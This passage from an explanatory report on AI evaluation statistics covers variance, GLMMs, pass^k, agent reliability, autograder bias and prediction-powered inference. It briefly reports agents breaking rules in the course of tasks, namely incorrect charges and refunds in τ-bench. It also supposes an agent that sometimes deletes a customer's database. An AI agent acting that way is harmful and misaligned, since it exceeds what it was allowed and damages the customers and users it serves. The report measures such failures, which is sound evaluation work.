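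Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show what an average can hide. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models averaged about 83 percent on both. They were more consistent from one attempt to the next on individual Penguins questions, but their performance varied more between those questions. For pass/fail answers from one AI model, these findings go together, because the two variances have a fixed sum:

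$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

When average accuracy μ is 83 percent, the sum is 0.14, so a task with more variance between questions must have less within them.

The difference matters to a user who can ask a question more than once, since asking again helps only if the model is inconsistent. If the model has an 83 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, the majority answer from three attempts will be right about 92 percent of the time on a yes/no test. But voting doesn't help every inconsistent model. A model that always answered 66 percent of yes/no questions correctly and answered the rest at random would also average 83 percent, and voting would not raise that average.

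### Testing the assumptions

A standard error for generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample, but benchmark questions rarely are one. At best, GPQA-Diamond represents questions that similar experts would write and that would pass the same filter. These may differ greatly from the questions working chemists ask, and the standard error formula can't correct for that difference.

Questions may also come in groups. If each of 20 writers contributed five of the 100 questions, and results on the same writer's questions were correlated at 0.2, the standard error with one attempt per question would rise from 4.6 points to about 6.1. Evaluators can adjust for this if they know who wrote each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs data on individual benchmark items. Without such data, outsiders can't check the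 groups or separate the two variances.

The bell curve for difficulty is another assumption. To produce the variances in the worked example, the curve would need a spread of nearly 7 in log-odds, which would give about 70 percent of the questions a success rate below 5 percent or above 95. Two separate clusters of easy and hard questions could also produce results like these, and 100 questions may be too few to tell which explanation is right. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions than simpler methods, but points out that GLMMs provide some ways to check those assumptions. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the report, recommends GLMMs in several situations, the first of which is when a benchmark is "not very large". Extra precision is most useful on smaller benchmarks, but the shape of the curve is also hardest to check with fewer questions.

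*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a more flexible alternative, a mixture of several beta distributions, which can have more than one peak. Its estimates from 5 attempts per task were close to a reference based on 80. This suggests that evaluators can relax the bell-curve assumption without needing many more attempts.

Difficulty estimates also depend on which AI models were tested. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined a closely related family of statistical models, which psychologists developed for exams. They ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question-level estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. NIST's 22 models are few by the standards of human testing, so its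 difficulty estimates are better for finding suspicious questions than for ranking questions precisely by difficulty.

The logit link also assumes that making a question harder reduces every AI model's log-odds by the same amount. A small comparison in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives this assumption limited support. For six models tested on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, the slope between the two sets of scores was 0.98 in log-odds, close to the 1 that a constant shift would give, and 1.31 in percentages. But with only six models, the interval for the log-odds slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and the two tests also differ in format.

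The choice of link function can also change how the variance divides. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied AI graders that judged whether answers were safe. Disagreement over particular answers accounted for 44 percent of the variance in a linear model and 87 percent in a logit model of the same data. This problem is worst when nearly all the results are the same, and in this study 94 percent of answers were rated safe. NIST's comparison of Penguins and Fallacies is less vulnerable because the averages were equal.

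### One ability for every subject

CAISI later used a related statistical model in its official assessments. In its May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models, and gave each AI model a single ability score and each task a single difficulty score. The chance of success was again the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. CAISI chose this version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". On its scale, an AI model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

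This version assumes that a stronger AI model has better odds of success on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 points and DeepSeek 800, so Opus should have had about three times DeepSeek's odds on each one. Opus scored higher on CAISI's test of rewriting software in another programming language, 60 percent to 44, while DeepSeek scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. Chance could explain any one of the gaps in mathematics, but together they suggest that a single number doesn't capture real differences between subjects.

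CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 avoided some of this problem by fitting a separate statistical model to cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025), but its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The second result is more relevant to a policymaker concerned with hacking.

The assumption can also affect individual scores. DeepSeek's 32 percent on a set of hacking challenges was partly an estimate, because CAISI used the statistical model to infer the full score from a subset of tasks. Any comparison of that figure with a fully measured score therefore also depends on the statistical model.

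*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions. This happens when the statistical model treats some questions as better indicators of ability than others. CAISI's statistical model treats all questions as equally good indicators, so two AI models with the same average score on the same equally weighted questions would receive the same ability estimate.

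### What the interval leaves out

Generalized accuracy covers new questions, but it doesn't automatically cover new prompts, scaffolds or graders. Messing shows that intervals which ignore prompts and graders become less trustworthy as the number of questions grows. If the choice of prompt typically moves a score by 2 points, the standard error for performance across prompts can't fall below 2 points in a test with one prompt, however many questions it has. But the ordinary interval keeps shrinking as the number of questions grows. On MMLU, it was only about 43 percent as wide as one that accounted for the choice of prompt and AI model. Evaluators could fix much of this underestimate by testing several prompts and adding a term for them to the GLMM.

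For agents, scaffolds cause a similar problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted Bayesian mixed models to results from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability R, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between AI models. With n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds,

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

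Here σ_M² is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ_MT² and σ_MS² measure how much the models' relative scores depend on the task and the scaffold, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the one for scaffolds. If σ_MS² is as large as σ_M² and the test uses two scaffolds, R cannot exceed two thirds, however many tasks the test includes.

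The rankings of complete systems (an AI model plus its scaffold) had a reliability of at least 0.93. For the AI models alone, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even unlimited tasks would have raised it by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of rankings across different kinds of work from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are uncertain because six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. Still, they suggest that an evaluator who wants to rank AI models should consider adding a scaffold or another benchmark before writing more tasks of the same kind.

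Another criticism is that accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not whether anyone can catch its errors. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes this argument, though it credits NIST AI 800-3 with improving the statistics. Two agents with 95 percent accuracy pose different risks if only one flags its doubtful answers. Better error bars won't reveal this difference, so evaluators have to measure it separately.

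### Agreement and disagreement with HiBayES

The NIST and AISI methods have much in common. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use mixed models with a logit link in HiBayES, and the two methods should produce similar estimates given the same terms and plenty of data. NIST puts more emphasis on choosing between the two kinds of accuracy. It also reports confidence intervals, while HiBayES uses priors and reports Bayesian intervals.

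*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* favors the Bayesian version over the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount and type of data.

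## Repeated attempts, error bars and consistency in published test reports

Readers can calculate error bars for a published score only if the evaluators disclose how many tasks and attempts produced it. NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, covers these disclosures. NIST released the draft in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems.

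Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still referred evaluators to the initial draft in July. In November, NIST invited comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### What CAISI asks evaluators to report

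In the draft, CAISI asks evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests they consider publishing results for individual test items as well as overall scores. A reader who had the result of every attempt at every item could calculate any of the measures in this section, but almost none of them can be calculated from an overall average.

CAISI distinguishes random variation between attempts from variation due to which questions are in the test. NIST AI 800-3 uses the same distinction to separate the two kinds of accuracy. CAISI also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, though either can change the score. It describes releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behavior as emerging practices.

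NIST's draft AI 800-2 lists the number of attempts per item as a scoring setting that evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. Princeton University researchers objected in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent is consistent.

The International Network adds that evaluators should state how they combine several attempts at the same item, such as by taking the average, counting the item as solved if any attempt succeeds, or using the majority answer. Each method measures something different. The Network also wants evaluators to record the exact versions of the model and test code, so that others can trace a result to the software that produced it.

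### Average success and dependable success

An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of independent attempts at a task will succeed five times running only 33 percent of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. The chance that all k attempts succeed is often written pass^k, to distinguish it from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. With c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

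For eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22 percent. Raising the observed 80 percent success rate to the fifth power gives 33 percent, but that shortcut overestimates on average, just as the similar shortcut for pass@k underestimates.

An agent's chance of succeeding repeatedly is also hard to estimate precisely. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts at a task, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate is 71 to 87 percent. The corresponding interval for its chance of five successes in a row is 18 to 49 percent.

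On a test with many tasks, the average score doesn't determine either measure. These three imaginary agents all average 80 percent on ten tasks:

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in five attempts | Five successes in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80 percent chance on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Always solves six tasks, has a 50 percent chance on the other four | 80% | 99% | 61% |
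| Always solves eight tasks, never solves the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent is the most dangerous when used by an attacker who can keep trying. The third is the best choice for a company that runs the same ten tasks every day, because the company can give the two it can't do to someone else.

That advantage disappears if the company can't tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail. Given twenty different jobs drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, each of the three agents has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at all of them.

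Consistent failure can be worse than occasional failure. If a thousand people ask the third agent to do a task it always fails, all of them get a bad result, and trying again doesn't help. With the first agent, about 200 would get a bad result, and the disagreement between its answers would be a warning sign.

### What readers can learn from government reports

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each model they published a technical report and a short overview, such as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In an appendix to the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) included the prompt for the AI grader that the American institute used in its safeguard tests. Another team would need details like this to repeat the tests.

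The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. UK AISI's software tests have their own sections on methods and results. Even in a joint report, two institutes may calculate percentages differently, so readers have to check the methods before comparing results. If a model has a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, an institute that averages ten attempts would report about 30 percent, while one that counts a task as solved when any of the ten succeeds would report about 97 percent.

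Averages in later reports also don't show how consistently models succeed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI wrote that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The increase is good evidence of progress on these tasks, but the models might always solve the same half of them, or they might have an even chance of solving each one on any attempt. In the second case, an attacker with five attempts would succeed on 97 percent of the tasks, while a security team that needed five successes in a row would manage it on only 3 percent.

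Results on real tasks probably lie between those extremes. GPT-5, for instance, scored about one half on average on METR's longer software tasks but reliably solved only about a third of them.

AISI's reports on simulated networks give more information about consistency, because they include the number of attempts and successes. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 60 percent, an attacker using it would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 94 percent of the time, but would succeed in all three only 22 percent of the time.

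On Zero Energy, the hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with an 80 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 about 7 percent of the time. The result is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds from that starting point, but twelve runs are too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in twenty.

The ability scores in CAISI's 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that Claude Opus 4.6 has about a 76 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance of solving. If those are the chances on each independent attempt, Opus is about 1.5 times as likely as DeepSeek to solve the task once, but about eight times as likely to solve it five times in a row (25 percent versus 3 percent).

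The ability scores don't show whether those are the chances on each attempt. DeepSeek might always solve one task and never solve another that is equally difficult for AI models in general, but CAISI's statistical model would give it the same chance on both. The scores are useful for ranking models by overall ability, but measuring consistency would require the results of repeated attempts at individual tasks.

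Some government test results are never published. NIST (2026) lists confidential sharing of evaluation results as a feature of CAISI's agreements, which include three with frontier AI companies. Confidentiality can keep dangerous details secret, but it also means the published reports may not represent all the testing.

### The Princeton study of fourteen models

The researchers at Princeton University based their comment on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. They ran each task five times and also varied the conditions, for instance by rewording instructions, reordering data fields and simulating software faults.

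Their measures fall into four groups, drawn from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. The safety measures count rule violations and rate how much harm those violations could do.

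The main finding is that accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, measured by a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only marginally. The researchers conclude that people who deploy agents can't assume a more capable model is more reliable.

Part of such a gap could be arithmetic. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10 to 50 percent, the chance that two attempts at a task have the same outcome falls from 82 to 50 percent. The agent has become far more useful but less consistent. If its chance of success then rises to 90 percent, the chance of matching outcomes returns to 82 percent. A consistency measure has to correct for accuracy, or an agent that always fails will get a perfect score.

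In the robustness tests, agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. A benchmark with one fixed wording per task would miss this problem, even if it were run many times.

Most agents were also poor at predicting their own failures. The researchers measured this in several ways, because an agent's confidence can be accurate on average without being useful. For example, if an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and always says it is 80 percent confident, it is well calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but that confidence doesn't help a user decide which tasks to check.

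A second agent also completes 80 tasks, but it is 95 percent confident about 80 of them, of which it completes 76, and 20 percent confident about the other 20, of which it completes 4. A user who checks only those 20 will catch 16 of its 20 failures. Checking 20 of the first agent's tasks would catch about four. A proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an agent that reports its true confidence, can detect the difference. One common rule is the Brier score,

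$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

where f_i is the stated confidence on task i and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. The first agent gets 0.16 and the second gets 0.07.

Faulty benchmarks can badly distort these measures. The researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. When they kept only tasks without known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. For example, an agent that is 95 percent confident on each of 100 tasks and completes 95 of them is perfectly calibrated. If ten of those successes are graded as failures because of wrong answer keys, its measured accuracy falls to 85 percent and it appears overconfident by ten points.

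The researchers also used an AI model to search τ-bench transcripts for broken rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for the agents of late 2026. Five runs per task are too few to judge an agent on any one task, since an agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each run will succeed in all five about a third of the time and look perfectly consistent. The average over many tasks is more trustworthy.

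Their advice would also raise the cost of testing a model on AISI's 71 cyber tasks from about $3,550 to about $14,200, because all five attempts would be repeated with reworded instructions, again with altered data and again with simulated faults.

### Which measure suits which question

When evaluators use pass@k to judge the risk of misuse, k should be the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. Even then, pass@k can overstate the risk if a failed attempt makes later ones less likely to succeed. After a failed break-in, for example, a company may fix the weakness or watch its network more closely. Evaluators who test on networks without defenders can't measure this effect.

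Average success is a useful measure for someone who wants to know how much work an agent will complete over many tasks, provided that a failure does little harm and is easy to notice. The International Network recommends average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Researchers at Princeton University say that 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that works alone.

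A user who relies on an agent to repeat the same task needs pass^k or a minimum success rate, and demonstrating a high one takes many attempts. If every attempt succeeds, the number needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above p is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

Testers need 29 successes in a row to establish a success rate above 90 percent, and 299 to establish one above 99 percent. If one attempt fails, they need 45 successes in 46 attempts to establish a rate above 90 percent.

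The same calculation applies to rare but serious failures, such as deleting a customer's database. If an agent does this in 1 percent of runs, evaluators have a 37 percent chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs. Finding no cases in 100 runs shows only that the true rate is probably below about 3 percent. An agent that runs thousands of times a day could still delete dozens of databases, so evaluators who report no failures should also publish the number of runs.

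## Checking AI graders against human graders

Every calculation so far assumes that the grades are right. That assumption is weakest for open-ended questions. If a user asks for a laboratory procedure, for example, several plans might work, and the grader has to judge whether the model's plan is one of them.

In its early tests, AISI relied more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, 2024) explains that open-ended questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and that a model can't answer them by ruling out the wrong options. Answers were typically 100 to 400 words long, and AISI usually collected five per question. Having experts grade every answer would have been too slow and expensive, so AISI used an autograder.

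### Rubrics and AISI's early autograders

AISI's question-and-answer rubrics described what counted as a correct, partly correct or incorrect answer to each question. AISI prompted the autograder to use only information in the rubric, accept synonyms, and give refusals a separate grade. The prompt also included two examples of graded answers.

The choice of examples in an autograder's prompt can bias its grades. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples. When most examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal majority of rejections had no such effect.

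For each new AI system, AISI typically had experts grade 50 answers per test and compared their grades with the autograder's. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

where D_observed is how much the graders disagree and D_expected is how much they would disagree if their grades were matched at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. AISI's finished tests typically had values between 0.75 and 0.90. Better prompts improved the autograder most. Repeating each grading and taking the most common grade helped less.

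Longer answers were harder to grade. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, 2024) describes tests in which a model writes step-by-step instructions for a scientific project, such as genetically engineering a petunia. The rubric scores each plan from 0 to 10. The autograder checks the requirements for each level in turn, starting from the lowest, and stops at the first failure. A score of 5 or more means the plan is "feasible", with no essential part missing. The autograder grades each plan ten times, and AISI reports the median.

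On the petunia task, the autograder rated 86 percent of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. Experts regraded a small sample of the plans it had rated feasible, from all the tested models, and lowered the scores of more than 70 percent of these. Many plans used a generic vector (the DNA that carries a new gene into the plant), which the autograder tended to accept although the rubric required a named one. Taking the median of ten gradings doesn't help with such an error, because the autograder can make it every time.

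The 70 percent figure doesn't show how many plans were unfeasible, since an expert might have lowered a score only from 8 to 7. Experts also saw only plans that the autograder had passed, so they could not find good plans that it had failed. Pencharz and colleagues warn that the autograder can fail a good plan if the plan uses a valid method that the rubric doesn't list.

Other rubrics add up points. In *FrontierScience* (2026), each research question has a list of pass/fail items worth 10 points in total, and an answer that earns 7 counts as a success. Under this method, answers get credit for good work after an early mistake, but an answer can pass without an essential step if that step is worth only 3 points. AISI reported a points score beside its ladder score because two plans might both stop at level 2 even though one was nearly complete.

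### The Skewed Score framework

Comparing average grades can show that an autograder is too strict or too lenient, but not why. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's method for measuring graders' biases and the tested models' quality in a single regression. It uses the same software as HiBayES.

The outcome is a score from 1 to 10. These scores have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal, so the method assumes that each answer has a position φ on a hidden continuous scale. Boundaries c_j, called cutpoints, divide that scale into scores:

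$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{score}_i \le j) = c_j - \varphi_i$$

In the simplest useful version, the position depends on who graded the answer and which AI model wrote it:

$$\varphi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{grader}_i + \beta_2 \cdot \text{model}_i$$

The grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, so the autograder's severity or leniency is 2β₁. The model variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B, so the difference in quality between the models is 2β₂. Because both graders score both models' answers, the regression can separate the two effects. If the autograder is equally strict with both models, its severity doesn't affect the comparison between them.

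Dubois and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary researcher's data, adding a term for each new question:

| Question | Term | Simulated data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the autograder stricter than a person? | Grader | 100 answers, graded by one person and one autograder | The autograder gives lower scores |
| Which model is better? | Model | 50 questions, each answered by models A and B | A is better, and the autograder is still stricter |
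| Do autograders favor their own model's answers? | Each pairing of grader and model | One person and two autograders, one related to each model | Some sign of favoritism, but the intervals partly overlap |
| Do autograders as a group differ from people? | An average for each group of graders | Three people and three autograders | People give higher scores |
| Do graders disagree more on some questions? | Question, and each pairing of grader and question | Four questions, each answered 25 times by each model | Some questions are harder, but disagreement is similar on all four |
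| Do graders prefer longer answers? | Difference in length, with a separate effect for each grader | Choices between pairs of answers from three models | The autograder prefers longer answers |

The data are simulated, so the results show how to use the method but not how biased real autograders are. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in charts, but it lists the cutpoints from one analysis. With those cutpoints, an answer at position 2 on the hidden scale has a 67 percent chance of scoring 6 or more. A grader stricter by one unit would lower that chance to 43 percent and the average score by about two thirds of a point. The cutpoints are unevenly spaced, with a score of 6 covering 1.8 units and a score of 9 only 0.6, so a one-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement on the hidden scale.

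Favoritism, where an autograder scores its own model too highly, is the hardest bias to identify. Suppose autograder A gives model A an average of 7 and model B an average of 6, while autograder B gives model A a 5 and model B a 6. If human graders rate the models equally, each autograder favors its own model. If they rate model A one point higher, autograder A is right about the gap and only autograder B is biased. AISI compared its early autograders with human graders and found no sign of favoritism, but Dubois and colleagues cite several studies that did. Comparison with human graders is just as important for length bias. Longer answers may be better, so an autograder's preference for them is evidence of bias only if it is stronger than people's.

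The fifth case shows why a measure of agreement can mislead. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests that the graders agreed less than they would by chance. But alpha was much higher after Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average severity. For example, if a person gives equal numbers of 5s, 6s and 7s, and an autograder scores every answer exactly two points lower, alpha is about −0.2, even though the two rank the answers identically. Unlike random disagreement, a fixed shift like this is easy to correct.

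Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader's bias as negligible if the whole interval for its coefficient lies between −0.18 and 0.18. One hundred answers are too few to show this, because by a standard approximation the interval for β₁ would extend about 0.25 either way even if the two graders' average scores were identical. The researcher would need about 200 answers, or an analysis that uses the fact that both graders scored the same ones.

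### Prediction-powered inference

The International Network recommends another method, prediction-powered inference, for correcting a test's overall score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a general way to combine a small set of reliable measurements with many machine predictions, without assuming anything about how the machine makes them.

Suppose an autograder passes 62 percent of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, chosen at random, it passes 63 percent and human graders pass 55 percent. It is therefore too lenient by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54 percent. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this as

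$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where p̂ is the autograder's pass rate on the large set, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the autograder's and the human's grades (1 or 0) on the m answers that both graded. The variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(\hat Y - Y)}{m}$$

Having only 2,000 answers adds little uncertainty here. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the 8-point correction with only 200 answers, and it depends on how often the graders disagree. If they disagree on 8 percent of answers, always because the autograder is more lenient, the 95 percent interval is about 50 to 58 percent. If they disagree on 20 percent, with the autograder more lenient on 14 percent and stricter on 6, the correction is still 8 points, but the interval widens to about 48 to 60 percent. The uncorrected score has a much narrower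 interval, 60 to 64 percent, but it is centered on the wrong value.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the autograder less weight when it is less reliable:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{both}})$$

Here Ȳ is the human pass rate and p̂_both is the autograder's pass rate on the same 200 answers. With λ = 1, this is the original method (55 + 62 − 63 = 54). With λ = 0, it ignores the autograder. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. These are the margins of error in the example:

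| Method | Graders disagree on 8% of answers | Graders disagree on 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 | ±5.7 |

A good autograder makes 200 human grades about as informative as 500, while a poor one adds little. Chen and colleagues' test on real data, which used people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, shows the same limit. They treated a random tenth of the votes as the human sample. For some combinations of chatbots and autograder, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90 percent of the time but were 27 to 30 points wide. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these weak autograders seem to have added no precision.

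The sample that humans grade must also be random. AISI could not have used its check on the petunia plans to make the correction, because the check left out every plan that the autograder had marked as failing.

### Disagreement among human graders

Prediction-powered inference corrects an autograder toward the average human grade, so any mistakes the human graders make carry over into the result. How often human graders and an autograder agree also depends on what they are judging. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, the autograder matched experts on all 41 judgments of whether a submission had followed the set direction, but on only about 69 percent of judgments of scientific quality and impact.

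Asking experts to approve an AI grader's work is a weaker check than having them grade independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts found 96 percent of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the scores they had given independently had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the autograder's (1 would mean the same order). The researchers report that people agreed with one another only about as well.

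Autograders can still be worth using if the alternative is a non-expert human grader. RAND, an American research organization, found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points in its autograders. But in a small pilot, the best single-rubric autograder did at least as well as non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The Network suggests using several autograders and measuring how well they agree. Its members used two, along with human annotators, in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. But two autograders may agree because they make the same mistake.

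### Corrections that don't carry over

An autograder's errors can differ between models, so reusing a correction measured on one model would save money but could give another model the wrong score. Suppose the 8-point correction comes from model A's answers. Model B writes more polished answers, and the autograder passes 70 percent of them where people would pass 55 percent. Subtracting 8 points gives model B 62 percent, which is still 7 points too high.

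Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error in real data. The test used a correction borrowed from medical screening,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the autograder passes and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The denominator, called J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When J is 0.1, a 2-point error in the pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

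On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two autograders were less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and one had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The autograders' raw grades put Gemma about 12 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that deficit to 33 points with one autograder and 22 with the other, and the intervals excluded a tie. PPI++, which used separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap.

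AISI collects 50 new expert grades for each system, which guards against the worst of these failures. But 50 graded answers would be enough to estimate the correction in the earlier example only to within 7 to 12 points. The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* addresses this problem by sharing information between related tasks that each have only a few human grades.

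### Whether graders keep up with the models they grade

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warned in 2024 that an autograder that works well on a weak model's answers may fail on a stronger model's. Pencharz and colleagues found problems with rubrics as newer models wrote more detailed plans. Human graders may also struggle, since AISI reports that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since beaten them by up to 60 percent.

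The evidence from 2026 is indirect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models tried to improve flawed answers, and autograders picked the better answer from pairs in which one should always win. The autograders were less accurate on questions where a model had failed to improve the answer without help. This suggests that a model is a poor judge of work it could not do itself, although the difficulty of the questions could explain both failures. Fiedler's autograders made errors even though they were larger than the models they graded, so a grader can fail without falling behind the models it grades. A direct test would have one autograder and a panel of experts grade answers from several generations of models, and check whether their agreement declines for newer models.

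Detailed rubrics should help, because it's easier to check whether a plan names a particular gene than to judge the plan as a whole. Evaluators can also switch to a newer autograder, but if the new one is more lenient, the next model will seem to have improved more than it has. To avoid this, they can keep the old model's answers, regrade them with the new autograder, and have experts check random samples of both models' answers.

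## Reading agents' transcripts to check whether a test worked

Even a correct grade doesn't show why an attempt failed. An attempt scores zero whether the model lacked the skill, refused, misread an instruction, used up its token budget or had a broken tool. If a model fails 60 of 100 attempts, its pass rate is 40 percent even if 30 of those failures happened because a program was missing.

An agent's transcript often shows why it scored poorly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected such cases, which evaluators had found by reading transcripts. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10 percent. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent.

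Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test, and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered the measured rate of five successes in a row by nearly 50 percent. Small faults lower this rate more than they lower the average success rate. If an error in the test causes one run in ten to fail, an otherwise perfect agent still succeeds in 90 percent of runs but has only a 59 percent chance of five successes in a row.

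### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025 AISI published *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of its own cyber tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers, A and B, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had each made ten attempts at 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. They ran in a ReAct scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on flag submissions. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the tasks at least once.

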